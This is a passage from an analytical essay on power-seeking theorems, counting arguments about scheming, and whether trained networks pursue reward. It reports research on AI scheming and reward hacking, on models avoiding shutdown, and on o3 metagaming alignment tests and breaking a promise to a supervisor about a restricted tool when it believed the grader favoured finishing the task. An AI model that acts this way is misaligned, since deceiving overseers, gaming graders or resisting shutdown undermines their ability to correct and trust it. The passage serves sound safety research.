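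The theorem also covers lopsided probability distributions over reward functions, but its conclusion is then about permutations of the distribution. For example, one distribution above puts 90 percent of the probability on goals that favor shutdown. Permuting the states moves that 90 percent to each of the ten states equally often, so the agent will probably avoid shutdown under nine tenths of the permuted distributions. Training produces only one distribution, which may be in the remaining tenth.

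### Splitting shutdown into many states

The count is just as sensitive to how a modeller describes shutdown. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a group of states he calls Dreamland, each standing for a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two of its states in one step but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do on either side of the eight-state example. In that case, by Proposition 6.9, entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as going left or right, for most reward functions and at every discount rate. Three states are enough if the agent can also stay in each one, since the right-hand side of the example has only three.

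A Dreamland of $m$ states counts like the $m$ terminal states in the previous section, so the very patient agent does best to settle there in $m/(m+k)$ of the permutations. With nine alternatives ($k=9$), nine dream states make the odds even, and 81 reduce avoidance to 10 percent, just as the factor of 81 did. Here, splitting one state into 81 and counting them equally has the same effect as giving the original state 81 times the weight. So a modeller who counts permutations equally has already chosen a set of weights by drawing up the list of states.

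Thorstad uses Dreamland to pose a dilemma for defenders of the theorem. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then giving agents a Dreamland would easily remove the danger. Or they can answer that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are much alike and would value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but thinks it abandons the kind of counting used to argue that most agents would avoid shutdown.

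The easy fix probably wouldn't work, because there is no obvious reason for a network to develop 81 separate attitudes to counting sheep. The second answer is therefore better, and it requires defenders to give up less than Thorstad suggests. They can count only those differences between outcomes that a goal might plausibly depend on, instead of counting states.

Turner pointed out that practical reward functions depend on observable features, such as dots eaten in Pac-Man or touchdowns in football. Most permutations of such a function are implausible as objectives, because they give some states high rewards and others low ones by no simple rule. So he worked out a version of the theory that permutes the weights a goal gives to features, rather than the rewards of individual states. In one small example, the left path leads to two states where the agent can stay, both marked with a triangle,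 and the right path leads to three, each marked with a circle or a star. If every state can have its own reward, his earlier results guarantee only that going right is optimal for at least half of the permutations. If reward depends only on shape, the guarantee rises to two thirds, since two of the three shapes are on the right.

Counting features also deals with Dreamland. If all the dream states share one feature and each of the nine alternatives has its own, the 81 states count as one again:

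| Model, with nine alternatives to shutdown | Probability of avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|
| One shutdown state, equal weights | 90% |
| One shutdown state, each shutdown-favoring goal 81 times likelier | 10% |
| One shutdown state, each shutdown-favoring goal 81 times less likely | 99.9% |
| 81 dream states, equal weights on permutations of states | 10% |
| 81 dream states that share one feature, equal weights on permutations of features | 90% |
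| "Running" and "shut down" as the only two features, equal weights | 50% |

The last row shows why this is only a partial answer. Turner noted that a crude set of features can reduce a thousand-to-one majority to an even split. The signs of the weights matter too. Suppose developers train an agent to play the strategy game StarCraft II and reward it for a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, the agent learns to gather that resource, which requires staying in the game. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away, and then losing makes no difference to its reward. Permuting negative weights never produces a positive one, so the theorem doesn't apply in this case.

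Turner's general condition requires the swap to turn every plausible goal that favors the smaller set of options into another plausible goal. He expects this to hold where it matters, because developers can specify a wide variety of objectives. That is reasonable for objectives that people write down, but a forecast depends on the features the network's own goal responds to, which developers don't choose directly.

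### Could the agent easily have had other goals?

Thorstad uses Dreamland to argue that the threat is not durable, meaning that a simple technical change would remove it. He also argues that the theorem is too weak to support the case for catastrophe, an objection he calls *premise shifting*. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which Thorstad places later in the argument, as a reply to people who say we could always switch off a dangerous system. Appealing to POWER does not supply the missing support either, because an agent can seek POWER to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

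This is a good objection to citing the theorem as proof of catastrophe, but it doesn't affect the more modest claim about shutdown. Thorstad describes that claim as being about agents whose goals would already disempower humanity if achieved, though the theorem isn't restricted to such agents. If it did transfer to trained networks, it would also apply to networks with harmless goals, which their developers would still want to be able to switch off and correct.

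His third challenge, which he calls the *motivational inertness* of involution, is to the use of permutations. An involution is the kind of swap that the proof uses. An agent in the eight-state example might value shutdown at 3, L1 and L2 at 2 each, R1 and R2 at 1 each, and everything else at 0. It will shut itself down. If the agent is very patient, shutdown is the single best outcome in only about 19 percent of the permutations of these values, but the agent acts on the values it has. The permutations describe other possible agents, and they are relevant only if this one could easily have turned out like them.

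Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Half the permutations of these values favor robbery. If you add blackmail and murder to the options, three quarters of the permutations favor harming her, but he is no more likely to do it.

Thorstad is right that the number of bad options doesn't by itself make a bad choice likely. But his example persuades because we know a good deal about how people like him grow up, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how networks acquire goals. He thinks a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. His evidence is mostly that language models show moral understanding. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose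 only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It refused, which shows the model could recognize an appalling plan, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a network would do. Inertness removes one reason to expect resistance to shutdown, but it isn't a reason to expect compliance.

Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), was more careful to separate moral understanding from moral motivation. It raised five challenges, including premise shifting and threat durability, which reappear in the 2026 paper. A third, designer neutrality, was that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build a system. Thorstad argued that treating a permuted reward function as relevant requires claiming that the designers or the environment could easily have produced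 it, and Turner and colleagues had not argued for that claim. In the 2026 paper this challenge became motivational inertness, which also includes the old lady example, previously part of a separate challenge about amoral agents. The 2026 paper no longer lists the wise fool problem, Thorstad's complaint that theorists imagine agents clever enough to defeat humanity but model them with tools too simple to capture human thought.

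### Random desires

Another way to test the argument is to assume that an agent's goals are random and see how much follows. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, and uses a number $D(W)$ to represent how much she likes each "world" $W$. A world is a complete way that things might turn out, including what Sia chooses. Gallow assumes that we expect the same value of $D(W)$ for every world, that $D(W)$ is as likely to be above that value by any given amount as below it by the same amount, and that learning how much Sia likes one world tells us nothing about how much she likes another. Sia picks the act $A$ with the highest expected utility, $\sum_W D(W)\,P_A(W)$, where $P_A(W)$ is how likely world $W$ is if she does $A$.

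Under these assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer any act to a second one as the reverse. With only two options, there is no bias at all. With three or more, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If her desires for different worlds follow the same normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, our uncertainty about the value of an act has a standard deviation of

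$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

An act with a certain outcome has the full spread $\sigma$, while an act that leads to a fair coin toss between two outcomes has a spread of about $0.71\sigma$, because good and bad draws partly cancel. A wider spread makes an act more likely to be either the best or the worst available. When offered one certain act and two such coin tosses, Sia chooses the certain act about 37 percent of the time and each gamble about 32 percent, a small bias toward the certain act. Gallow also proves that, with $n$ acts available, each has a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$ of being chosen, which is 25 percent for three acts.

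A larger bias favors choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others. If we are equally uncertain about how much she wants each of the ten, today's prize is her favorite only a tenth of the time, so she waits the other nine tenths. The same arithmetic gave 90 percent for avoiding shutdown. But Gallow shows that this isn't a bias toward staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying and the same choice again if she survives. Playing allows many more plans, so if her desires are random, she will usually play.

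Gallow also finds that Sia tends to preserve her desires. If she keeps them, she can choose between two outcomes later. If she changes them in a particular way, she will certainly take the first. Changing them is best only if it beats both of the results she could get by keeping them. If the values she assigns to the three results are drawn independently from the same distribution, this happens a third of the time. Gallow claims only that preservation has better than even odds in many decisions. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

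He finds no general bias toward acquiring resources or technology or toward self-improvement, and concludes that random desires give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome. For instance, wiping out humanity might leave more to chance, because nobody can predict how people would respond.

But the missing bias toward resources depends heavily on the third assumption, that Sia's desires for different worlds are independent. Under that assumption, learning that she loves a world with a million paperclips gives you no reason to think she would like a world with a million and one. An agent like that has little general use for resources such as steel. Resources are useful to agents whose goals treat similar outcomes similarly, as most goals that people can describe do. The doubts about equal weights therefore apply to arguments from random goals against instrumental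 convergence as much as to arguments for it. Gallow accepts that training Sia for a task might make her more likely to want to do it. He sets this aside to see what randomness alone implies, and ends by calling for empirical work on what desires AI systems will have.

### Which goals gradient descent favors

The most heated argument about weights has been over *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training in order to pursue a different goal later. Joe Carlsmith suggested in a report that many different goals would lead a network to scheme and so earn high reward, while a network needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward without scheming. On this argument, other things being equal, we should expect gradient descent to produce a schemer.

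Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. They took a network that other researchers had trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, and the researchers trained the network on only 992 problems. Practically all functions that get those 992 right get nearly all the others wrong. If gradient descent had picked among these functions at random, the network would have learned nothing useful about addition, but it did well on problems it had never seen.

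A neural network can fit its training data and still be useless on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such networks by deliberately rewarding them for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks had nearly perfect training scores but did no better than chance on new data, and their parameters were often close to those of good networks. Ordinary training instead produced a network that got 98.5 percent of new examples right.

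This is strong evidence against giving every function equal weight. Turner, who had seen a draft, agreed. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He had written two papers making such arguments, including the 2021 power-seeking paper.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who defended the counting argument, agreed that counting functions is invalid but said he had always counted parameter settings. The difference matters because a simple function can be computed by many more settings than a complicated one. Suppose a network has 20 parameters, each of which is 0 or 1. If a simple function fixes only five of them and leaves the rest free, 32,768 settings compute it. If a complicated function fixes fifteen, only 32 settings do. Drawing settings at random then favors the simple function by about a thousand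 to one, and this sort of preference would make a network generalize. So the addition example refutes the argument from counting functions but not the one from counting settings.

The remaining question is which goals correspond to the most parameter settings. One defender of the counting argument suggested that a simple design might leave the goal to whatever random values the network started with. Almost any such goal would then survive training, because a network clever enough to scheme would give the right answers whatever its goal. Belrose and Pope think current evidence points the other way. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, while a schemer must change its behavior sharply on a subtle cue. They made these points only briefly, yet put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, which is far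 more confident than their evidence supports. Turner thinks nobody can yet calculate what share of parameter settings leads to scheming, and reports that Hubinger also doubts that anyone understands the space of settings well enough to make the counting argument effectively.

Success on new addition problems doesn't answer the question either, since a schemer would pass those tests too. A more useful experiment has two goals that fit the training data equally well but lead to different behavior elsewhere. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed to one by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who trained a network to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the network learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes, the network learned to get the coin,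 even though an astronomical number of bizarre rules also fit those episodes. So gradient descent was not like a random draw from all the rules that fit. The first result is less comforting, because the simple rule that gradient descent favored wasn't the one the researchers wanted. And a network that plays a small video game can't scheme, so neither result shows which goals training would favor in one that could.

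The dispute was still going in May 2026, when *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* set out the general form of such arguments: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". The addition and coin results are strong reasons to expect ordinary generalization, but the two sides disagree about whether they are also reasons to expect a system that understands its own training to have the intended goal.

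### What a majority is worth without the weights

Defenders of counting arguments can admit that they don't know how likely training is to produce each goal and still argue that the burden of proof is on their critics. If most of the goals an agent might have would lead it to avoid shutdown, anyone who expects it to accept shutdown should explain what makes the exceptions likely. Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he found this kind of argument the most compelling version of his own. He said that there seem to be many ways for a network to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid them all. Belrose and Pope answered that people could have said the same about overfitting and would have been wrong. Some readers replied that engineers had put a lot of work into preventing overfitting, so it was reasonable to worry about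 it before they succeeded.

In the example with nine alternatives, suppose you have no idea whether training favors or disfavors shutdown, and think it equally likely that $w$ is 81 or 1/81. The probability of avoiding shutdown is then 10 percent in one case and 99.9 percent in the other, which averages to about 55 percent. The average stays above one half for any such reciprocal pair of weights, as long as there is more than one alternative. So the defenders are right that the majority still matters. But uncertainty about the weights has reduced the forecast from 90 percent to about 55 percent, and the number of alternatives still depends on the modeller's list of states. Later theorems count only goals that are compatible with training, but they still require a rule for weighting those goals.

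Turner and colleagues warn in their 2021 paper that designers choose reward functions on purpose, not at random. This is a reason to expect $w$ to be far from 1, but it doesn't show whether $w$ is above or below 1. Developers have little use for a network that always prefers to be off, so they will tend to train that preference away. They want a network that works until somebody asks it to stop. A model of that goal needs states that record whether anyone has asked, and the weight that matters is how much more likely training makes goals that respond to the request.

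## From reward and optimality to what a network learns

The forecasts in the previous section assumed a network that has some goal and pursues it perfectly. Training doesn't guarantee perfection, so a theorem about optimal policies helps predict a real network's behavior only if nearly optimal policies make the same choices. It also matters which goal the network is nearly optimal for. Many writers have assumed it is the training reward. Alex Turner, the lead author of the 2021 power-seeking paper, once shared this assumption but later became its best-known critic.

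### How large the difference in value must be

Suppose an agent that avoids shutdown can expect a total reward of 100, and one that accepts shutdown can expect 99.5. Avoiding shutdown is optimal. But a policy within 1 percent of the optimum needs to earn only 99, so it could accept shutdown every time. Now suppose that accepting is worth only 20. A policy that accepts with probability $p$, and otherwise plays perfectly, earns

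$$100-80p,$$

which is 99 or more only if $p$ is at most 1/80, or 1.25 percent.

In general, if a policy falls short of the optimum by at most $\varepsilon$, and the two options differ in value by $\Delta$, then

$$p\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta}.$$

If the gap is smaller than the error, this bound is above 1 and rules nothing out. To guarantee that the policy avoids shutdown more often than not, the gap must be more than twice the error. Both must be measured in units of reward, because a percentage of the optimum depends on where zero is. Adding 1,000 to both totals doesn't change which option is better, but an error of 1 percent of the optimum is then 11 points, and the policy could accept shutdown 13.75 percent of the time.

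The power-seeking theorem is about how many reward functions favor each option, regardless of how much better that option is than the others. When rewards are random, though, the difference is usually large. For example, suppose the very patient agent has nine alternatives to shutdown, and each of the ten rewards is drawn at random between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then best for 10 percent of the reward functions. A policy that can fall 1 percent short of the optimum could always accept shutdown for 10.9 percent of them, and one that can fall 20 percent short could do so for 28 percent. In this case, the argument from the theorem still works when optimization is quite sloppy.

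The bound is much weaker if the agent rarely faces the choice. If the choice comes up in one episode in a thousand, a policy that always accepts shutdown, earning 20 points instead of 100 in that episode, loses only 0.08 points on average, which is well within 1 percent of optimal. The bound rules out such a policy only when the choice comes up more than once in 80 episodes, and probably very few training tasks give a network a way to avoid being switched off.

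### Why convergence proofs don't carry over

If training provably converged to the optimum, enough of it would shrink the error below any gap. Such proofs exist for *tabular* reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm stores a separate number for every state, or for every action in every state. The simplest version, value iteration, starts with arbitrary estimates $V_0$ and repeatedly applies

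$$V_{k+1}(s)=R(s)+\gamma\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_k(s').$$

Each sweep multiplies the largest error in the table by $\gamma$ or less. At $\gamma=0.9$, less than 0.003 percent of the original error remains after 100 sweeps. The agent can then follow a good policy by choosing the action with the highest estimate. Other tabular algorithms learn from experience, without knowing the probabilities in advance. Their proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

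A neural network has no separate entry for each state. Its parameters affect its estimates for many states at once, so correcting one estimate can spoil another. A standard kind of counterexample needs only two states. The first leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and the reward is always 0, so both true values are 0. Suppose the "network" has a single parameter $w$ and estimates the first state's value as $w$ and the second's as $2w$. It can represent the right answer exactly, with $w=0$. But at $\gamma=0.9$, both states have a target of $0.9\times 2w=1.8w$, and the new $w$ that fits the two targets best (by least squares) is

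$$\frac{1\times1.8w+2\times1.8w}{1^2+2^2}=1.08w.$$

Unless $w$ starts at exactly 0, the error grows by 8 percent with every sweep, so after 100 sweeps it is about 2,200 times larger. If the values were stored in a table, the same procedure would reduce the error to almost nothing.

Engineers have ways to keep training stable, and mathematicians have proved convergence for special cases, such as using a linear function to estimate the value of a fixed policy from that policy's own experience. But there is no general guarantee of convergence for large networks. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network toward actions that turned out well. These methods can't strengthen a strategy that the network never tries, and Turner has pointed out that an agent that tried every action at least once in the physical world would quickly destroy itself.

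Even a network that converged would be optimal only for the situations it was trained on. Two policies can both be optimal in those situations and behave differently everywhere else.

### Reward as a training signal

In 2022, Turner argued that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent tries to get. He concentrated on policy-gradient methods, whose basic update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

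Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\alpha$ is a step size, and the gradient is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes action $a$ more likely in situation $s$. The advantage $A$ is how much better the result was than expected. If a network solves a problem a quarter of the time, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, then a correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. The reward therefore sets the strength and direction of each update, a point Turner repeated in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. The formula doesn't require the network to represent the reward or want it.

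Turner's example was a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computation led the robot to do this, which probably concerned trash. If the robot later works out that the button changes its own parameters, it could press the button itself, but that would only make it more inclined to press buttons, and a robot that cares about trash has no reason to want this. Hutter's AIXI would seize the button because it maximizes reward by definition, but Turner doubted that real training produces agents that approach AIXI.

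Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward during training. If an agent earns reward by reaching a goal that is the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects just as strongly as reaching the goal. The usual argument for expecting agents to seek reward is that training selects for it. Turner answered that evolution selected for reproductive fitness, but few people make fitness their aim.

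The standard demonstration is CoinRun, the game from the previous section in which a network learned to go right instead of going for the coin. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the network keeps its skill in new situations but directs it at the wrong thing. Someone who applied a theorem about optimal policies to CoinRun's reward function would wrongly predict that the network goes to the coin wherever the coin is. The network also wasn't pursuing reward for its own sake.

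One critic of Turner's argument replied that a system that understands the world well will tend to score better by choosing actions because they lead to reward than by simply trying to do the task, so gradient descent should favor reward-seeking. Part of Turner's case against this was that a network has no concept of reward until training has already strengthened other motives. That fits a robot that learns from scratch, but not a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning before its own begins. By 2025, Turner had withdrawn this part of the argument and considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, though he still predicted that ordinary training wouldn't produce it spontaneously.

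### Do language models pursue their grader?

The best evidence comes from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained with a long stretch of reinforcement learning on capabilities before any safety training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined snapshots from that stretch. They found that "metagaming", reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model is in, increased in tests of both capabilities and alignment. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although its training included no alignment environments. The model also searched more often for a grader that it assumed was there. In one test, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning barely changed, so longer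 reasoning doesn't explain the trend.

A model can think about its grader without trying to please it. Successful reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by a route the designers didn't intend, stayed very rare over this part of training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also say that when the model did misbehave, its reasoning didn't directly reveal why. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a hostile rereading of their transcripts, questions whether they show any metagaming. One disputed transcript comes from a set of questions designed to test what a model knows about its own situation, and a model has an ordinary reason to think about oversight when it is asked about oversight.

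Safety training had mixed effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 percent of samples to 2.7 percent by the time OpenAI released o3. In an impossible coding task it fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent, and in a test where a high score would count against the model, it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the large drop reflects better motives or reasoning that the model no longer writes down. A commenter on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* attributed the released model's lower scores in that environment to safety training. The commenter also quoted OpenAI researchers' observation that further capabilities training had raised reasoning about reward again in models that had already had safety training.

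*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's beliefs about a grader change what it does. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The documents never show an AI system acting on the preferences. If both copies follow the grader, they will write code in opposite styles.

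The documents need to set the grader's preference against another party's. In early trials where they gave only one party's preference, models often inferred that other parties shared it, so a change in style could have been an attempt to please the user. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

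By this method, o3's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, on average across 14 coding tests. Its preferences between other parties changed little. In a further test with more at stake, the model promises a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it.

| o3 snapshot | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished |
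|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise differ between the two conditions by a factor of about 2 for the early snapshot and about 68 for the late one. In both conditions, the late snapshot usually did what it believed the grader wanted rather than what it believed its developer wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, reports a similar effect in the log-falsification test. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient in general, because both conditions reduced the early snapshot's rate of broken promises well below its original level. That would lower the rates in both conditions, but it wouldn't explain why the difference between them is so much larger for the late snapshot.

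Evidence from other models is less direct. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of the training episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, which changed its behavior and lowered its training reward. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, however, describes many attempts to get models to learn reward hacking through reinforcement learning. The models learned it very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for hacks. A model can also hack its reward without seeking reward. For example, a model that has learned to skip difficult tests is hacking its reward even if it has no internal representation of a grader.

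### How much of Turner's claim survives

The o3 results count against part of what Turner argued in 2022. Thoughts about reward can arise early enough for training to strengthen them, and this seems to have happened in at least one large training run. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* asserted in 2024 that nobody had used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward, a claim that is much harder to defend now. Turner's test for a reward optimizer was whether it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. When the late snapshot believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it gave up the task 91 percent of the time.

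The evidence strengthens his more basic claim that training on a reward doesn't by definition produce an agent that wants it. The same network was far less sensitive to the grader early in training than late, so researchers had to discover how it responded to reward. CoinRun also supports this claim.

Turner still defends a stronger claim, which remains open, that ordinary training won't produce a system whose main aim is its own reward signal. He said that a refutation would require a system that chooses reward over the task more than 70 percent of the time in a wide range of tasks, and that tries to influence the signal itself, for example by tampering with it. Højmark and colleagues covered a narrow range of tasks and didn't test for tampering. They also count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or for some further purpose, such as avoiding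 modification.

That last distinction matters for the power-seeking theorem. A model that cares only about the grader's approval in the current episode has no reason to mind being shut down afterwards. If it instead wants approval so that its developers won't modify it, it has a longer-term goal to which the theorem might apply, but we can't infer that goal from the training reward. So even good evidence that a network seeks reward doesn't justify using the training reward function in the theorem.

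### Spherical cows

Turner had once argued the other side. While he was developing the theory of power-seeking, he had an online exchange with Richard Ngo, lead author of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, about Turner's claim that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. Ngo thought this depended on how the agent develops. He thought a highly intelligent planner with no goals yet would probably acquire them if trained on a random reward function, but a network that starts out random would probably get stuck early and never form anything like a goal.

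Turner agreed that the course of training matters and said he had mostly been discussing optimal policies. Ngo replied that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He gave the example of a human optimal for reproductive success, who would probably be born knowing a vast amount, which doesn't help predict what actual people do.

Turner disagreed. He pointed out that people often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimum, though he conceded that the proofs he knew of covered tabular algorithms, which nobody uses for serious work. He added that anyone whose proposal is unsafe at the optimum needs a strong explanation of why realistic training would be safe, and that the optimal case is easier to study, so it is a sensible place to start. Ngo answered that hardly any of the nontrivial proofs hold for neural networks, and that an optimal policy for anything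 like the real world would require infinite computation. He joked that studying policies within $\varepsilon$ of optimal was better by about $\varepsilon$. He also said he could tell that AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing StarCraft, wasn't going to take over the world, even though he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the game.

Turner compared himself to someone who explains how a spherical cow rolls downhill and is told that real cows aren't spheres. He argued that starting with the sphere and then considering which differences matter works better than refusing to think about spherical cows. Ngo replied that some simplified models are useful and others reduce understanding, and that Turner hadn't shown which kind his was. In Ngo's version of the analogy, the cow had infinite weight, so it seemed to roll downhill when the hill was really falling into it. He accused the field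 of using models of "fundamentally different phenomena" from the ones it wanted to understand. He said an optimal tabular policy is a cheat sheet, which resembles skill only in very simple cases, and compared such models to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies.

Turner took the objection seriously and gave an example of the mistake Ngo had in mind. Suppose some convoluted series of actions would make an agent a god. For most goals, it would be optimal to start the series immediately, but this doesn't help to predict a real agent, which may never find those actions. He thought shutdown was different. People can already see that staying on helps an agent achieve most goals, so a superintelligent agent could see it too. Similarly, he couldn't predict Garry Kasparov's opening move but was confident that Kasparov wouldn't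 let him win in two moves.

The value-gap calculation shows why Turner's distinction is a good one. An agent doesn't have to be optimal to avoid shutdown if the loss from being shut down is large and easy to see. The model of an ideal agent is useful in such cases, but misleading when only an ideal agent could find the best option.

Ngo raised another objection that this answer doesn't address. Instrumental convergence concerns how an agent pursues its learned goals after training, and the space of goals a network might learn is very different from the space of reward functions. Gradient descent might be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing agents that plan for outcomes. Turner called this a different concern from the first but agreed that it was important. He suggested that the theorems help predict what a superintelligent agent won't do, assuming training has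 given it the intended goal.

He later added a note to the thread saying that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies and that he had been "very wrong to disagree". He called his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less impactful. He still found the theorems interesting for a narrower purpose, understanding an agent with an internal utility function over the outcomes it considers when it plans. Whether a trained network has such a function inside it is a separate empirical question.

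Turner had begun to doubt maximization before his 2022 argument. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he called maximizing an objective an unnatural frame for the properties people want from a powerful AI system. Drawing on the power-seeking paper, he thought that maximizing nearly any objective would lead to catastrophe. In 2024 he wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems because he had believed that reinforcement learning creates reward maximizers.

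He is still proud of the 2021 paper and considers it well written within its scope. But he thinks it strongly encourages readers to mistake the reward for the agent's goal, and he has added disclaimers to it. He prefers the sequel, which drops the assumption of optimality and, in his words, "actually has a shot of being applicable to realistic agents".

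## Power-seeking theorems with weaker assumptions

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner's sequel with Prasad Tadepalli of Oregon State University, argues that power-seeking tendencies depend on whether a change in the agent's reward function can redirect it to a different outcome, not on whether the agent is optimal. Other researchers have since tried to remove other assumptions, but each had to add a new one, which is an improvement only if the new assumption is easier to justify for a real network.

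### Retargetable decisions

In the simplest example, a Pac-Man player either dies to a ghost immediately or survives and ends with a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0, in some order. An optimal player dies only when death is worth 10, which happens in two of the six orders. In both cases, swapping the values of death and either fruit gives an order in which the player survives.

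In general, let $f(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that a decision procedure brings about an outcome in the set $A$ when its parameter is $\theta$. The parameter is usually a reward function, but it can be any setting whose entries someone could shuffle. The procedure is *$n$-retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if each orbit has $n$ permutations $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ that meet these conditions whenever the procedure favors $A$ at $\theta$:

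1. Each permutation reverses the preference, so $f(A\mid\phi_i\theta)<f(B\mid\phi_i\theta)$.
2. Each permuted setting $\phi_i\theta$ is still one of the settings under consideration.
3. Different permutations never produce the same setting, even from different starting points.

The main result, Theorem 3.6, is that in every orbit

$$\#\{\theta': f(B\mid\theta')>f(A\mid\theta')\}\;\ge\;n\cdot\#\{\theta': f(B\mid\theta')<f(A\mid\theta')\}.$$

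The proof is the pairing argument from 2021, except that each setting that favors $A$ now has $n$ partners instead of one. The theorem also shows that more swaps guarantee a larger majority, which the 2021 paper left as an open question. Excluding ties, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the settings in an orbit favor $B$.

An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that the tendency holds for seven ways of choosing, provided $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$. An agent can take the best option, pick at random among those tied for best, take the worst, keep the best of a few drawn at random, or accept any option above a threshold (satisficing). It can also choose at random from, say, the top tenth of options (quantilizing), or choose each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its expected utility (Boltzmann rationality). Another theorem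 covers any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on expected utilities.

These are the player's chances of survival in the Pac-Man example under some of the rules:

| Rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Take the worst | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann-rational (temperature 1) | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 2/3 |
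| Accept anything worth 3 or more | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Pick an ending at random | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The averages agree because all these rules distinguish the endings only by their values. Averaged over every way of assigning the values, each ending comes up a third of the time under every rule. If you know nothing about an optimizer's goal, it is exactly as likely to survive as a player that picks an ending at random, with equal chances for each.

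The player still needs the skill to reach the ending it picks. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man that moves at random soon gets eaten. Instead of perfect optimization, they therefore assume that the agent can bring about the outcomes it selects and that its way of selecting them has no built-in favorites. The second assumption is doubtful for language models, which first learn to imitate human text and so favor some kinds of behavior before they receive any reward.

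### Montezuma's Revenge

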